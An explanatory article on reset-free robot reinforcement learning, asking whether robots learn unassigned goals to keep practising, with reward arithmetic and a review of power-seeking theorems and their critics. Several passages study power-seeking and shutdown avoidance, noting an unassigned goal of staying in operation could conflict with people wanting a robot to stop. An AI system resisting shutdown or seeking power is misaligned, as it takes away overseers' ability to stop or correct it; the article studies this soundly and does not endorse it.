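# Robots that practise without human resets, and whether they learn to protect their ability to keep practising

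## Why practising robots need resets, and what the question is

A robot hand learning by trial and error to turn an object in its palm often drops it, especially early in training. Learning then stops until the object is back in the hand. Returning the robot and its surroundings to a state from which it can attempt the task again is called a reset. *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports that roboticists had mostly handled resets by having a person put the object back, programming a second robot to do so, or building a reset device into the set-up.

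In reset-free learning, the robot does the resetting itself, with few or no resets from people or purpose-built machinery. Gupta and colleagues kept a robot hand practising for more than 60 hours this way. But the change may also affect what the robot learns. A robot that has to fetch its own dropped objects loses practice time with every drop, and it earns its reward by practising. So it might learn to keep objects close, or to avoid places it can't get back from, without anyone having asked for that. The question is whether this happens, or whether in each case the designers did ask for it or something other than the learner kept practice going.

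### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. At each step, the robot's software receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses a movement, called the action. The state then changes, and a program written by the designers calculates a numerical score, called the reward. For a hand that rolls two balls around its palm, the state might be 40 numbers describing the hand and the balls, and the action might be 24 numbers commanding the joints, chosen ten times a second. The policy is the rule that determines the action for each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the reward the robot receives.

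"More" needs a definition, because reward arrives over time. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, state the standard one. The learner should maximise the average, over everything chance might do, of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. It sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.00003 of an immediate one. With γ at 0.99 it counts for about 0.37.

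Many learning methods keep a running estimate of this sum for each state the robot might be in, called the value function, or the Q-function when it covers a state together with an action. Suppose a robot can earn one point per step for as long as its ball stays within reach, and nothing afterwards. The value of having the ball in reach is then 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points at γ = 0.9 and 100 points at γ = 0.99, so a robot that loses the ball loses ten times as much value under the longer horizon.

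Most reinforcement learning also divides experience into episodes, attempts with a beginning and an end, and the world is reset to a starting state after each one. In a simulator this takes no human effort. Sharma and colleagues point out that typical implementations run thousands or millions of episodes and assume a reset after every one. They put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. For a real robot, they think a person might reasonably step in every few hours or days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. The usual methods therefore need resets about a thousand times more often than a person could reasonably provide them.

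Episodes also limit what counts toward the total reward. The learner stops accumulating reward when the episode ends, and the total doesn't include the work of restoring the scene. If a drop ends the episode, the learner may lose the points it could still have earned in that episode, but it loses no points for the half minute a person spends retrieving the ball.

### What a reset costs

In *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019), Nagabandi, Konolige and colleagues taught a five-fingered robot hand to roll two Baoding balls around each other in its palm, training entirely on real hardware. After less than two hours of practice, the hand succeeded at 90-degree turns about 100% of the time and at the harder 180-degree turns about 54% of the time. An episode ended after ten seconds, or sooner if either ball fell. Two hours of practice at that length is at least 720 episodes,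 each ending in a request for a reset.

To meet those requests they built a ramp that funnelled dropped balls to one spot, where a second robot, a seven-jointed arm running a fixed program, picked them up and put them back in the palm. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024) use this set-up in *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* to illustrate how much human effort resets take even for a simple behaviour, because somebody had to position the ramp, provide an extra arm and script its movements.

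Without a mechanism to do the resets, people do them by hand. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), a review of practical experience, describes two such experiments. In one, a person kept bringing a puck back to where a robot's hockey stick could hit it. In the other, a person returned a walking robot to its start each time it reached the end of a five-metre workspace. Both experiments stopped after a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials, because the people doing the resets had begun to feel back pain. In experiments where robots practised grasping inside a bin, by contrast, raised walls kept the objects in, and the robot only had to open its gripper above the bin and move its arm home to reset. Some of those projects collected millions of trials.

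An irreversible state is one from which the robot cannot return by its own actions, such as when its arm has pushed an object out of reach. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* also covers tasks that are irreversible by nature, like welding, cutting paper or writing with a marker, where each new attempt needs new material. *Leave no Trace* (2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that crashes at speed and a robot that breaks the glasses it is learning to clean. These states are the main danger in reset-free learning because just one can end practice unless a person intervenes.

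The difficulty persists with newer and larger models. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to further train two vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The training covered 16 simulated tasks of the form "put this object on that receptacle". OpenVLA's success rate was 65% with a reset before every task, 37% with one reset per four tasks, and zero with one per 32. SpatialVLA's fell from 65% to 25% to 2% under the same conditions. Between resets, the objects spread out over the table and eventually left the arm's reach, after which the policy had few successes to learn from.

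*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026; a different Sharma) measured the human time that robot practice takes. A home-assembled arm moved a cube from a taped square into a tray and back again. In two of the five main sessions, the program called a person after two failures in a row. Those sessions took 10.4 seconds of human time per success, of which 7.1 were spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach. A single repair took 130 seconds. These figures come from one cheap arm and 20 minutes of robot time under that rule, so the exact split means little. Still, the lost cubes took far more time than the calls triggered by the rule itself, which accounted for only 0.8 seconds per success.

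### Three explanations and a way to tell them apart

Anyone running such a robot would therefore like it to look after its own workspace. Maintenance behaviour is any behaviour that keeps further attempts possible, whatever its cause. The definition leaves the cause open because a robot whose objects are still within reach after a day of practice looks much the same under three different explanations.

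The designers may have rewarded or programmed the behaviour directly, which makes it an assigned objective. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, supports a common version of this. A forward policy learns to move an object into a target bin. A reset policy, with its own Q-function and a reward for returning the object, learns to bring it back to the start.

Or the robot may keep its objects in reach only because doing so helps it earn some other reward. Suppose the designers reward a robot only for stacking cubes. The robot can't stack a cube that has fallen on the floor. If it has enough experience of losing cubes, its value estimates for states with a cube near the table's edge will fall, and its policy will avoid those states. Keeping cubes away from the edge is then an instrumental subgoal, one the robot pursues only for the sake of a different reward. This can happen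 only if the sum of rewards used in learning includes rewards from after the cube falls, which depends on how the designers set up and score the learning. Theorems on power-seeking describe when keeping options open is optimal.

A mechanism around the learner may also keep practice going without any contribution from the learner. The bin walls are the clearest example. A filter that blocks risky movements would be another, and so would a practice scheduler, the rule or program that decides which task the robot attempts next. Telrandhe and Sharma wrote their scheduler by hand. It starts the placing policy if the cube is in the taped square, starts the retrieving policy if the cube is in the tray, and calls a person if the cube is anywhere else. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a system in which coding agents improve robot policies, the agent restores the scene after each attempt through tool calls. For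 tasks that involve delicate contact, it starts the robot at the hardest part, such as the moment before a pin goes in.

Scripted resets can beat learned ones by a wide margin. Wu and colleagues used a scripted check to reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or left the workspace, and SpatialVLA's success rate rose from 14% to 64%. They also trained the policy to move objects back to valid positions, but this did no better than resetting on a fixed schedule, partly because the robot could lose objects while it was still learning to retrieve them. The scripted check stayed ahead when every method was allowed 1,000 resets. An observer who saw only the tidy table and the good success rate could easily credit the policy for resets that the script triggered.

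It matters which explanation is right. Designers know about the objectives and mechanisms they put in and can remove them, but a goal of staying in operation that nobody assigned could persist in a deployed robot and conflict with what people want, for instance when they want the robot to stop.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers can remove the explicit reward or the mechanism and see whether the behaviour remains. Telrandhe and Sharma accidentally ran a small version of this test. Their placing policy worked the first time it ran on its own, but failed all five times inside the practice loop. Each attempt in the loop began wherever the last one had left the arm, while every training demonstration began from a fixed home pose. Adding a programmed return to that pose between attempts fixed the problem. The policy had not been returning the arm itself and could not have learned to,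 because both policies imitated human demonstrations and stayed frozen while the robot practised.

Without the ramp and the second arm, the ball-rolling hand's practice would have ended at the first dropped ball. The hand also got better at not dropping the balls, which was an objective assigned through the task's reward. At each step, the program subtracted 5 points per unit of distance between the balls and their target positions, and a further 500 points for a drop. This reward explains the improvement, even though it looks like maintenance behaviour by the learner.

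Nagabandi and colleagues' system chose movements by planning with a learned model that predicts the next state, rather than by training a policy with a long-run value function. It used the model to try out 700 candidate sequences of movements, each lasting seven steps of a tenth of a second. It then blended the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher predicted reward, carried out the first movement and planned again. (The paper lists these settings for the task in general, without a separate entry for the physical hand.) Because the planner looked only 0.7 seconds ahead, it could avoid a drop that was about to happen but could not account for the practice it would lose over the following hour.

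Their published comparisons vary the network size, the planning horizon and several other design choices, but not the 500-point penalty. Even without that penalty, the distance term would still give a ball on the ramp a bad score. The removal test works only if it removes every reward for the behaviour, which may be impossible without abolishing the task when the task is to hold something.

A policy that learned to keep cubes off the edge under one reward will keep doing so for a while after the designers delete that reward, because nothing has changed the policy yet. A more informative test uses a robot trained without the reward from the beginning, or retrained without it for long enough that the old habit could fade. Even if that robot keeps cubes off the edge, it could be luck, since a slow, gentle policy may knock few cubes away. Lowering the discount factor provides a further check.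 If the behaviour is an instrumental subgoal, it should weaken when later rewards count for less, but there is no particular reason to expect this if it is a side effect of how the robot moves.

None of this is possible without a record of how people and other controllers intervened while the robot was learning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, asks that evaluations record recovery mechanisms along with the learning, including fixed fallback behaviour, human resets and any intervention that stops an attempted action from reaching the robot. It also warns that a fallback controller that steps in often can hide a decline in the underlying policy.

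## When a reward makes it worthwhile to keep objects within reach

A designer can work out on paper, mostly by arithmetic, whether losing an object lowers the total reward the robot is trained to increase. The answer depends on what earns reward, how much later rewards count and what happens after a loss.

### Two ways to score learning without resets

Sharma and colleagues define two settings. In the deployment setting, the robot practises without resets, and the experimenters then judge the resulting policy by how well it does the task from a fresh start. In the continuing setting, they judge the robot by the total reward it collects over its lifetime, with no separate test. For a cleaning robot, the deployment setting measures how well it can clean a messy house after training, while the continuing setting measures how clean the house stays as it learns.

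Both definitions start from a learning algorithm, A. At each step t, the algorithm takes in everything that has happened so far and outputs both an action for the robot to carry out now and a policy πₜ, which is its current best guess at how to do the task. The action doesn't have to come from that policy. For example, the robot can pull a door open while the algorithm refines a policy for closing it.

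In the deployment setting, a policy's score, J(π), is the usual expected discounted sum of rewards, measured from a fresh start.

The algorithm's score adds up how far its successive policies fall short of the best possible policy, π*:

D(A) = [J(π*) − J(π₀)] + [J(π*) − J(π₁)] + [J(π*) − J(π₂)] + …

A low D is good, and an algorithm gets one by producing good policies early. The continuing setting uses the average reward per step over an ever longer run of h steps:

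C(A) = limit, as h grows, of (1/h) × expected value of r₀ + r₁ + … + r_h

These are the rewards for what the robot actually does while it learns. The best-guess policies πₜ don't appear in the formula.

Sharma and colleagues recommend the deployment measure, D, for tasks that need many attempts when nobody is available to set those attempts up. They say it "incentivizes the agents" to learn by setting up their own practice problems. D is a score for algorithms, and no policy inside the robot receives it as reward, so this incentive is not a motive to practise that the robot itself acquires. In the benchmark that accompanies the definitions, the experimenters ran ten test attempts after every 10,000 training steps and did not let the algorithm learn from them.

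During practice, the policy that moves the robot maximises whatever reward the algorithm's author gave it. Sharma and colleagues make this point in an appendix, where they describe existing reset-free methods as different choices of "surrogate reward". One family alternates between the task reward and a reward for returning to the start, and another between the task reward and a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In both, practice is an objective the author assigned. The incentive in the deployment setting belongs to the researcher, who wants a low D and so writes or picks an algorithm that practises.

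This kind of incentive could in principle affect how the machine behaves. A program that searched through many algorithms and kept those with a low D would favour ones that set up practice problems, even if nobody had written practice into them. None of the methods in the benchmark works this way.

The continuing setting is a more promising place to look, because the robot's score there comes from its own actions. If a robot trains on its task reward over one unbroken lifetime, each lost object can reduce the reward it collects. The discount factor determines how much that loss affects learning. Sharma and colleagues note that replacing the long-run average with a discounted sum would require a discount factor much closer to 1 than the usual values. Their experiments used 0.99, with 100,000 to 400,000 steps between resets. Suppose a robot receives one point per step and nudges its object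 in a way that will tip it off the table 1,000 steps later, after which it receives no more points. The nudge reduces its discounted return by about 0.004 points at γ = 0.99 and by about 9,000 points at γ = 0.9999.

Designers can't simply raise the number, because learning over long horizons is hard. When Sharma and colleagues trained a simulated running cheetah with fewer and fewer resets, its performance fell sharply, even though it ran on an endless plain, where nothing needs resetting. They attribute the drop to the long chain of value estimates, each of which depends on the next. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps fixed the problem for the cheetah.

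### A fast grasp and a careful grasp

An invented example shows how a robot could come to protect an object without being asked to. The robot earns reward each time it picks up an object and sets it down again, using either a fast grasp or a careful one. Both take one step. The fast grasp earns 1 point, but with probability 0.05 the object then shoots off the table for good, and the robot earns nothing from then on. The careful grasp earns 0.8 points and never loses the object.

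A robot that always grasps carefully collects 0.8 + 0.8γ + 0.8γ² + …, which comes to 0.8/(1 − γ). For a robot that always grasps fast, call the total V. It gets 1 point now, and with probability 0.95 it faces the same situation one step later, so

V = 1 + 0.95γV, which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.95γ).

The careful grasp is better when 0.8/(1 − γ) is larger than 1/(1 − 0.95γ), which happens when γ is greater than 5/6, or about 0.83. If the object does come back, the fast grasp is worth more than 1/(1 − 0.95γ), by an amount that depends on the delay.

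| What happens after a loss | γ | Always fast | Always careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object never comes back | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| The object never comes back | 0.99 | 16.8 | 80 |
| A person returns it at once | 0.99 | 100 | 80 |
| It comes back after 5 unrewarded steps | 0.99 | 80.5 | 80 |
| It comes back after 6 unrewarded steps | 0.99 | 77.5 | 80 |
| It comes back after 100 unrewarded steps | 0.99 | 24.2 | 80 |

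With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and no one to fetch the object, the best policy gives up a fifth of its reward on every grasp to keep the object on the table. The reward contains no term for keeping it there. Being careful is worthwhile only because it makes later grasps possible, so it is an instrumental subgoal. At γ = 0.5, the same robot in the same room does better by being careless.

If a person returns the object at once, the robot has no reason to be careful. It grasps fast and collects 100 points instead of 80. Slower returns can make care worthwhile. A fast grasper loses the object once in 20 grasps on average, so if each return takes k steps, it earns 20 points in 20 + k steps. At k = 5 that is 0.8 points per step, the same as the careful grasper earns. Any longer delay favours care, whether someone else returns the object or the robot fetches it. A penalty for calling a person,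 which Sharma and colleagues also allow for, would have much the same effect.

The long-run average in C penalises losses even more heavily. If losses are permanent, the fast grasper's average is zero, and it would be zero even if it lost the object only once in a million grasps, because in an endless run it would eventually lose the object. Over a real run of 1,000 grasps, a one-in-a-million risk hardly matters. The deployment test can also reward careful grasping, but only for avoiding losses within the test itself. If the test allows ten grasps from a fresh start, always grasping fast scores slightly more than grasping carefully, with 8.03 points against 8. With eleven grasps, careful grasping scores more, with 8.8 points against 8.6.

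How the program records a loss matters as much as who picks up the object. If a person returns the object at once but the program treats the drop as the end of an episode, the learner counts no reward after the drop. A fast grasp is then worth 16.8 again, and the careful grasp is worth much more. An ordinary robot with an attendant and frequent resets can therefore have the same reason for care as a robot working alone, so careful handling by a reset-free robot doesn't show that the lack of resets caused it.

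The robot still has to find the best policy, and it learns that a loss is bad by losing things. If losses are permanent and nobody helps, a robot that starts out with the fast grasp loses its object after 20 grasps on average. It then has one example to learn from and nothing left to practise on. Occasional help solves this while still giving the robot a reason to be careful. If each step after a loss brings a 1% chance that someone returns the object, the robot can experience many losses, and at γ = 0.99 the careful grasp still has the higher discounted return, 80 against about 29. A robot is therefore more likely to learn to be careful if someone is slow to return lost objects than if nobody returns them.

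### Rewards for holding a goal discourage practice

The grasping robot earns reward for each grasp, so the same reward encourages it to keep the object and to use it again. Many robot tasks instead reward a state. A door-closing robot might earn 1 point for every step on which the door is shut. At γ = 0.99, shutting the door and leaving it shut earns a discounted total of 100. If the robot instead keeps opening and shutting the door, one step each way, it earns a point only on every second step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50. If one round of opening and shutting takes ten steps, the total drops to about 10.

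Under this reward, a robot that practises forgoes between half and nine-tenths of the total it could collect. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that a policy that maximises the reward for closing a door over its lifetime has no incentive to open the door again to practise closing it. Random exploration may lead it to open the door, but they consider this too inefficient to rely on.

Their simulated door task gives a rough check. An ordinary learner with only the closing reward had the door shut on 37% of its training steps, averaged over five runs, yet its final policy never closed the door from a fresh start. A learner with a second, assigned reward for opening the door had it shut on 33% of steps, a difference well within the noise, and its final policy succeeded every time. Practice can also increase reward in the continuing setting, since a robot that has mastered the door can keep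 it shut. A method that built a curriculum of practice goals had the door shut on 57% of steps. The ordinary learner would have earned more reward if it had mastered the door, but its reward gave it no reason to open the door so that it could practise closing it.

Rewarding a robot for maintaining a goal state can lead it to keep an object within reach but stop practising with it. An evaluator who checks only whether the object stays within reach would miss this.

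### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The grasping example has one reward, chosen to illustrate the point. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* what holds for most rewards in a given environment. They studied an agent in a world with a finite number of states. The agent has an optimal policy, which collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose a robot arm holding a cube can either put it on the middle of a table or drop it on the floor, out of reach. From the middle, the arm can later slide the cube to the left spot or the right spot, or leave it where it is. Each of the four resting places gives some reward per step. We don't know which reward is highest, so we assume that all four are drawn at random from the same range. Over a long horizon, the first few steps hardly matter, and the best policy is to get the cube to the place with the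 highest reward and leave it there. Each place is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are on the table, so the table is the right choice in 3/4 of cases. If only the next reward counts, the robot is comparing the middle spot with the floor, and each is equally likely to be better.

The proof works for any four different rewards, without assuming they are drawn at random. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four places, and the floor gets the highest reward in 6 of these. For each of those 6, swapping the floor's reward with the left spot's produces an assignment that favours the table, so the floor is never favoured in more assignments than the table. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the long-run patterns of states that the agent can reach by one action include a relabelled copy of those it can reach by another. Then, for every reward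 function, at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. The patterns must also be separate from one another in a way that forks between irreversible choices usually satisfy. In these theorems, "most reward functions" means most reshufflings.

They also give a measure of how much a state lets the agent do:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)]

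V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front stops POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards in the cube example are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the horizon is long, POWER is 0.75 in the middle of the table, which is the average of the highest of three draws, and 0.5 on the floor.

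The strongest results hold for an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. Turner and colleagues also have a version for every discount factor, but it needs symmetries that real environments rarely have. In one of their examples, a robot crosses a room with a vase in it. The theory suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it leaves the robot fewer options. The same reasoning applies to shutdown if the agent can't leave that state, and this application made the paper well known in AI safety.

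The theorem supports less about practising robots than it seems to. Once the cube is in the place that earns the most reward, the optimal policy leaves it there. Turner and colleagues note that alternating between two states is never strictly better than staying in the better one, provided the agent can stay there, because an average of two numbers can't exceed the larger. The robot therefore keeps its options open only until it has chosen a state. One corollary holds that optimal agents tend not to settle in any particular state, but this is again a count over rewards. It means that any given state is probably not the most rewarded one, and every robot could still idle somewhere. Repetition becomes optimal when the robot can't stay in the rewarded state, or when reward comes from completing an action, as with the grasps.

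Turner and colleagues also show that an action leading to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and the other to a state with 0.67, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random rewards.

### Random rewards and the rewards robots get

Most of the later debate depends on the fact that nobody gives a robot a random reward. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) mainly argues against a much larger claim, that AI agents are likely to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He objects that a tendency to avoid shutdown wouldn't establish this. That objection doesn't affect the modest claim about cubes, but two of his others do.

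He calls the reshuffled rewards "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the reward it has and not on rearrangements of it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one, since his values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, not from a random draw. Similarly, a designer who wants a table cleared might reward a robot arm for sweeping everything onto the floor. The arm will do so even though most reshufflings of that reward favour keeping things on the table. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that some reshufflings may be likelier than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

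His other objection is to the counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the agent can wander through but never leave. By the theorem's count, most rewards now favour going to Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as shutdown, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do. The cube example has the same weakness. If the arm can push the cube around among 97 spots on the floor but can't lift it back, the floor becomes the right choice in 97% of cases, even though the robot's task hasn't changed.

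In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts random desires for the sake of argument and finds that they lead to biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The careful grasp both leaves less to chance and allows more choices later, but these two biases can conflict. If a cube sits at the far edge of the table, a risky reach might bring it back to the middle or knock it off for good, while leaving it alone has a certain outcome but gives the robot less to do. In an online exchange with critics, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. He also defended random desires as the most natural and charitable way to read the claim, and asked those who object to name a better distribution.

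Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training gives the agent a goal, and that this goal is equally likely to be any in the training-compatible goal set, the set of goals compatible with its training. Training doesn't determine the rewards for states the agent never saw, so one can reshuffle those rewards without changing what the agent did in training. The counting argument then applies to the unseen states, so in a new situation where the agent can either shut down or carry on, it will probably carry on.

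For a robot, this might mean training at a table with raised sides, where no cube ever falls, and then taking the sides away. If every reward that fits the training is equally likely, the floor is one unseen place among many and is rarely the best. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a paper from June 2026, treats equal likelihood as a separate premise of the argument. It also notes that this assumption is awkward to state when there are infinitely many possible rewards, and that the result requires sufficiently little discounting. The assumption is hard to believe for a neural network, whose prediction about a cube on the floor will depend on what that scene resembles in its training. The argument is seldom needed for reset-free robots, because they lose objects during training and their data include the reward that follows.

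Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence that doesn't depend on counting states. He responds to earlier versions of Gallow's and Thorstad's papers, and agrees that the existing theorems make rather specific assumptions. In his framework, an agent has more power in situation A than in situation B if in A it could bring about everything it could in B, with the same probabilities, and something else. An agent with unknown goals is then more likely than not to choose A. If the extra possibilities extend in every direction, so that the agent could improve on any result available in B, it is practically certain to choose A.

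This applies well to the cube, because as long as the arm can push it off the table later, the robot can reach every outcome with the cube on the table that it could with the cube on the floor, and more. Dividing the floor into 97 spots makes no difference, since the robot can get the cube to those spots from the table too. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to survival, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed.

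The word "everything" is a problem because, as Tarsney grants, real choices rarely if ever rank so neatly. Most give up one possibility for another, as the careful grasp gives up 0.2 points each time. He also proves that no complete ranking by power can work for agents whose goals are unknown. For example, which of two tools gives the arm more power can depend on the task. Suppose the arm can place the cube only roughly. With the first tool, it can keep the cube out of any one of four spots, with an equal chance of landing in each of the other three. With the second, it can get the cube to a chosen spot half the time, with a one-in-six chance of landing in each of the others. If the task has one forbidden spot, the first tool succeeds every time and the second succeeds 83% of the time. If the task has one target spot, the first succeeds 33% of the time and the second 50%.

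Tarsney thinks the default tendency would be more informative about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are random. Nobody has to assume that a laboratory robot's goals are random, since its designers wrote the reward and can do the calculation for it directly.

### Optimal policies and learned ones

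Even with the right reward, the results so far cover only optimal policies, while robots use learned ones. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, accept that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, so they replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if changing its goal changes where it ends up. They consider decision-makers ranging from optimal to random and find that retargetability is enough to produce the tendency to seek power.

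The cube example shows why so little skill is needed. Suppose a poor learner gets the cube to the highest-reward place only 70% of the time and to each of the other three 10% of the time. Averaged over random rewards, the cube still ends up on the table in 3/4 of cases, the same as if the learner picked one of the four places at random. But this assumes that all four places are equally easy to hit. A clumsy arm can knock a cube onto the floor from almost anywhere, while getting it to the left spot takes control, so an arm that picks its motor commands at random could lose most of its cubes.

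In an appendix to the earlier paper, Turner and colleagues define power for an agent that knows only some of the policies open to it. An agent that acts at random gets the average of the available rewards. By that measure, an untrained robot can expect 0.5 whether the cube is on the table or on the floor. Keeping the cube on the table becomes valuable as the robot learns to do something with it. A reset-free robot therefore has the weakest reason to protect its objects early in training, when it drops them most often.

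Learned policies may also not pursue reward at all. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, reports that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. On that view, training uses reward to strengthen some behaviours over others, and the result may be a set of habits with no estimate of future reward. A robot could then handle cubes gently because gentle movements happened to precede reward, without taking into account the practice it would lose otherwise. Robots that learn a Q-function are a partial exception because they carry an explicit estimate of future reward, so an experimenter can move the cube towards the edge and see whether the estimate falls.

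## Robots rewarded only for the task stop practising or get stuck

A robot that earns a point for every step it spends at its goal should, in theory, get there once and stay. *Leave no Trace* reported this behaviour in 2017 in a simulated toy, a cup with a ball hanging below it. The learner moves the cup and earns 1 point for each step the ball is inside, with a discount factor of 0.99. A ball that leaves the cup just hangs below it, so the learner can always try again.

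A learner rewarded only for the task, running without resets, failed to learn to catch the ball from below. A second learner, also without outside resets, alternated with a reset policy rewarded for bringing the ball back to rest under the cup, and it learned the catch. According to the paper, the task-only learner failed because, once the ball was in the cup, it got the maximum reward by keeping it there. If it tipped the ball out and took 20 steps to catch it again, it would lose about 18 of the 100 points it could earn by holding the ball.

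The robot stopped practising even though the ball never left its reach. It kept practising only when the designers had added a reward for undoing the task. This result comes from one toy task with five runs per method, but it is what would be expected from the reward, and it also appeared in a harder task.

### A hand that leaves the object at the goal

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a three-fingered hand above a three-pronged object in a 30-centimetre box. The hand had to move the object to the centre of the box and turn it to a set angle. They counted how many steps of experience soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, needed before the object was close to the goal on average during training. The object counted as close if, for example, it was at the set angle and within about 4 centimetres of the centre,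 or at the centre and within 27 degrees of the set angle.

In the experiments, the learner received either the object's exact position and angle or only camera images. Its reward came from either a hand-written formula or a network trained on example pictures to recognise success.

| Input and reward | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position, hand-written reward | 200,000 steps | 500,000 steps |
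| Exact position, learned reward | 700,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
| Camera images, hand-written reward | 800,000 steps | never |
| Camera images, learned reward | never | never |

With exact positions, removing the resets added 300,000 steps to training but made no other apparent difference to the training scores. However, a hand can get an excellent training score by moving the object to the goal once and leaving it there. When Zhu and colleagues tested the policies from other starting positions, those trained without resets left the object far from the goal. They think this is probably because the hand saw very little besides the object at the goal during training.

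During training, the object sat safely in the middle of the box for hours. This is weak evidence that the hand learned to protect its ability to practise, since the box would have kept the object in anyway and the hand didn't use the opportunity to keep practising.

### A second controller that disturbs the scene

*The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (Gupta, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a summary of this work for general readers, describes two difficulties. With no reset to free it, a robot can get stuck for a long time. And once it has completed the task, "the optimal behavior is to stay at the goal".

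Their remedy for both is a perturbation controller, a second policy trained to move the scene into unfamiliar states. The program alternates between the task policy and the perturbation controller, running each for the same fixed number of steps. The perturbation controller's reward is a measure of novelty called random network distillation. One network has fixed, random weights, and a second network learns to predict its output in the situations the robot has met. The predictions are poor in situations the robot has rarely seen, so the prediction error can serve as the reward. In the published algorithm, the task policy also gets some of this novelty reward.

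A reset policy like the one in *Leave no Trace* returns the scene to one place, which makes each attempt more predictable. Zhu and colleagues wanted attempts to start from varied places, because a policy that always starts from one place may only work from there. In their simulations, a reset policy worked well enough for turning a valve and sliding beads, but its results on the free object varied widely with the reset positions chosen. The perturbation controller didn't require choosing reset positions and did well on all three tasks, provided the learner also had a network that compressed the camera images.

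On a real hand, with one camera and no resets, they trained two tasks. One was to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a target angle. The other was to slide four beads along a 22-centimetre rod, two to each end. A person first spent up to an hour per task collecting 200 pictures of success, and the hand then practised unattended, overnight. It learned to succeed from nearly all starting positions, while the same system without the perturbation controller failed from most of them. For the beads, success passed 80% after about 20 hours, against 10% for random movements. (The paper's captions disagree about the training times, giving 5 hours for one task and 17 for the other in both orders.)

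In the removal test, useful practice ended without the controller, and the designers had assigned the controller's novelty reward as an objective. The hardware tasks were also forgiving, because a valve that turns in place and beads on a rod can't roll away. Zhu and colleagues tried the free object only in simulation.

### Agents stuck in corners

Rewarding a robot for each completion of the task, rather than for time spent at the goal, should remove its reason to stop practising. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents this way in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, but the agents still failed, for a different reason.

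Most of their tasks took place on an 8-by-8 grid, of which the agent sees the 5-by-5 area around it. In one task, the agent makes a salad by finding lettuce and carrots and combining them. It earns 100 points for each salad, with no limit on the number, so it can keep earning points by making more. An agent trained without resets solved none of 100 test tasks, while one trained with a reset after each success or every 200 steps solved 12%. Without resets, the agent often ended up in corners or in areas with no ingredients.

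The agent was physically able to leave the corner, and it kept choosing at least a tenth of its moves at random. But a few random steps from a corner mostly lead to squares nearby. An agent that has rarely earned any reward estimates about equally low future reward everywhere, so it has no particular reason to prefer any direction.

Co-Reyes and colleagues then changed the surroundings but not the agent. In the salad task, ingredients appeared in random places more often. In a hunting task, the deer moved around more, and in a factory task, so did the workers who hand over wood and metal. They still tested the agent in the original, static versions. Without resets, these changes raised success from 0% to 70%. With both the changes and resets, success reached 95%.

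A changing world partly replaces resets because it brings new situations, and sometimes a carrot, to an agent sitting in a corner. In the factory task, an agent acting at random took an average of 908 steps to earn its first reward in the static version and 657 in the more dynamic one, though both figures varied a lot between runs. The agent also met a steadily wider range of situations as the workers moved more. But too much movement makes it hard to plan a sequence of steps, and performance was worse when the chance of a random change was 0.5 per step than when it was 0.1.

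What kept practice going was again something outside the learner, this time a supply of fresh vegetables.

### What happens as resets become rarer

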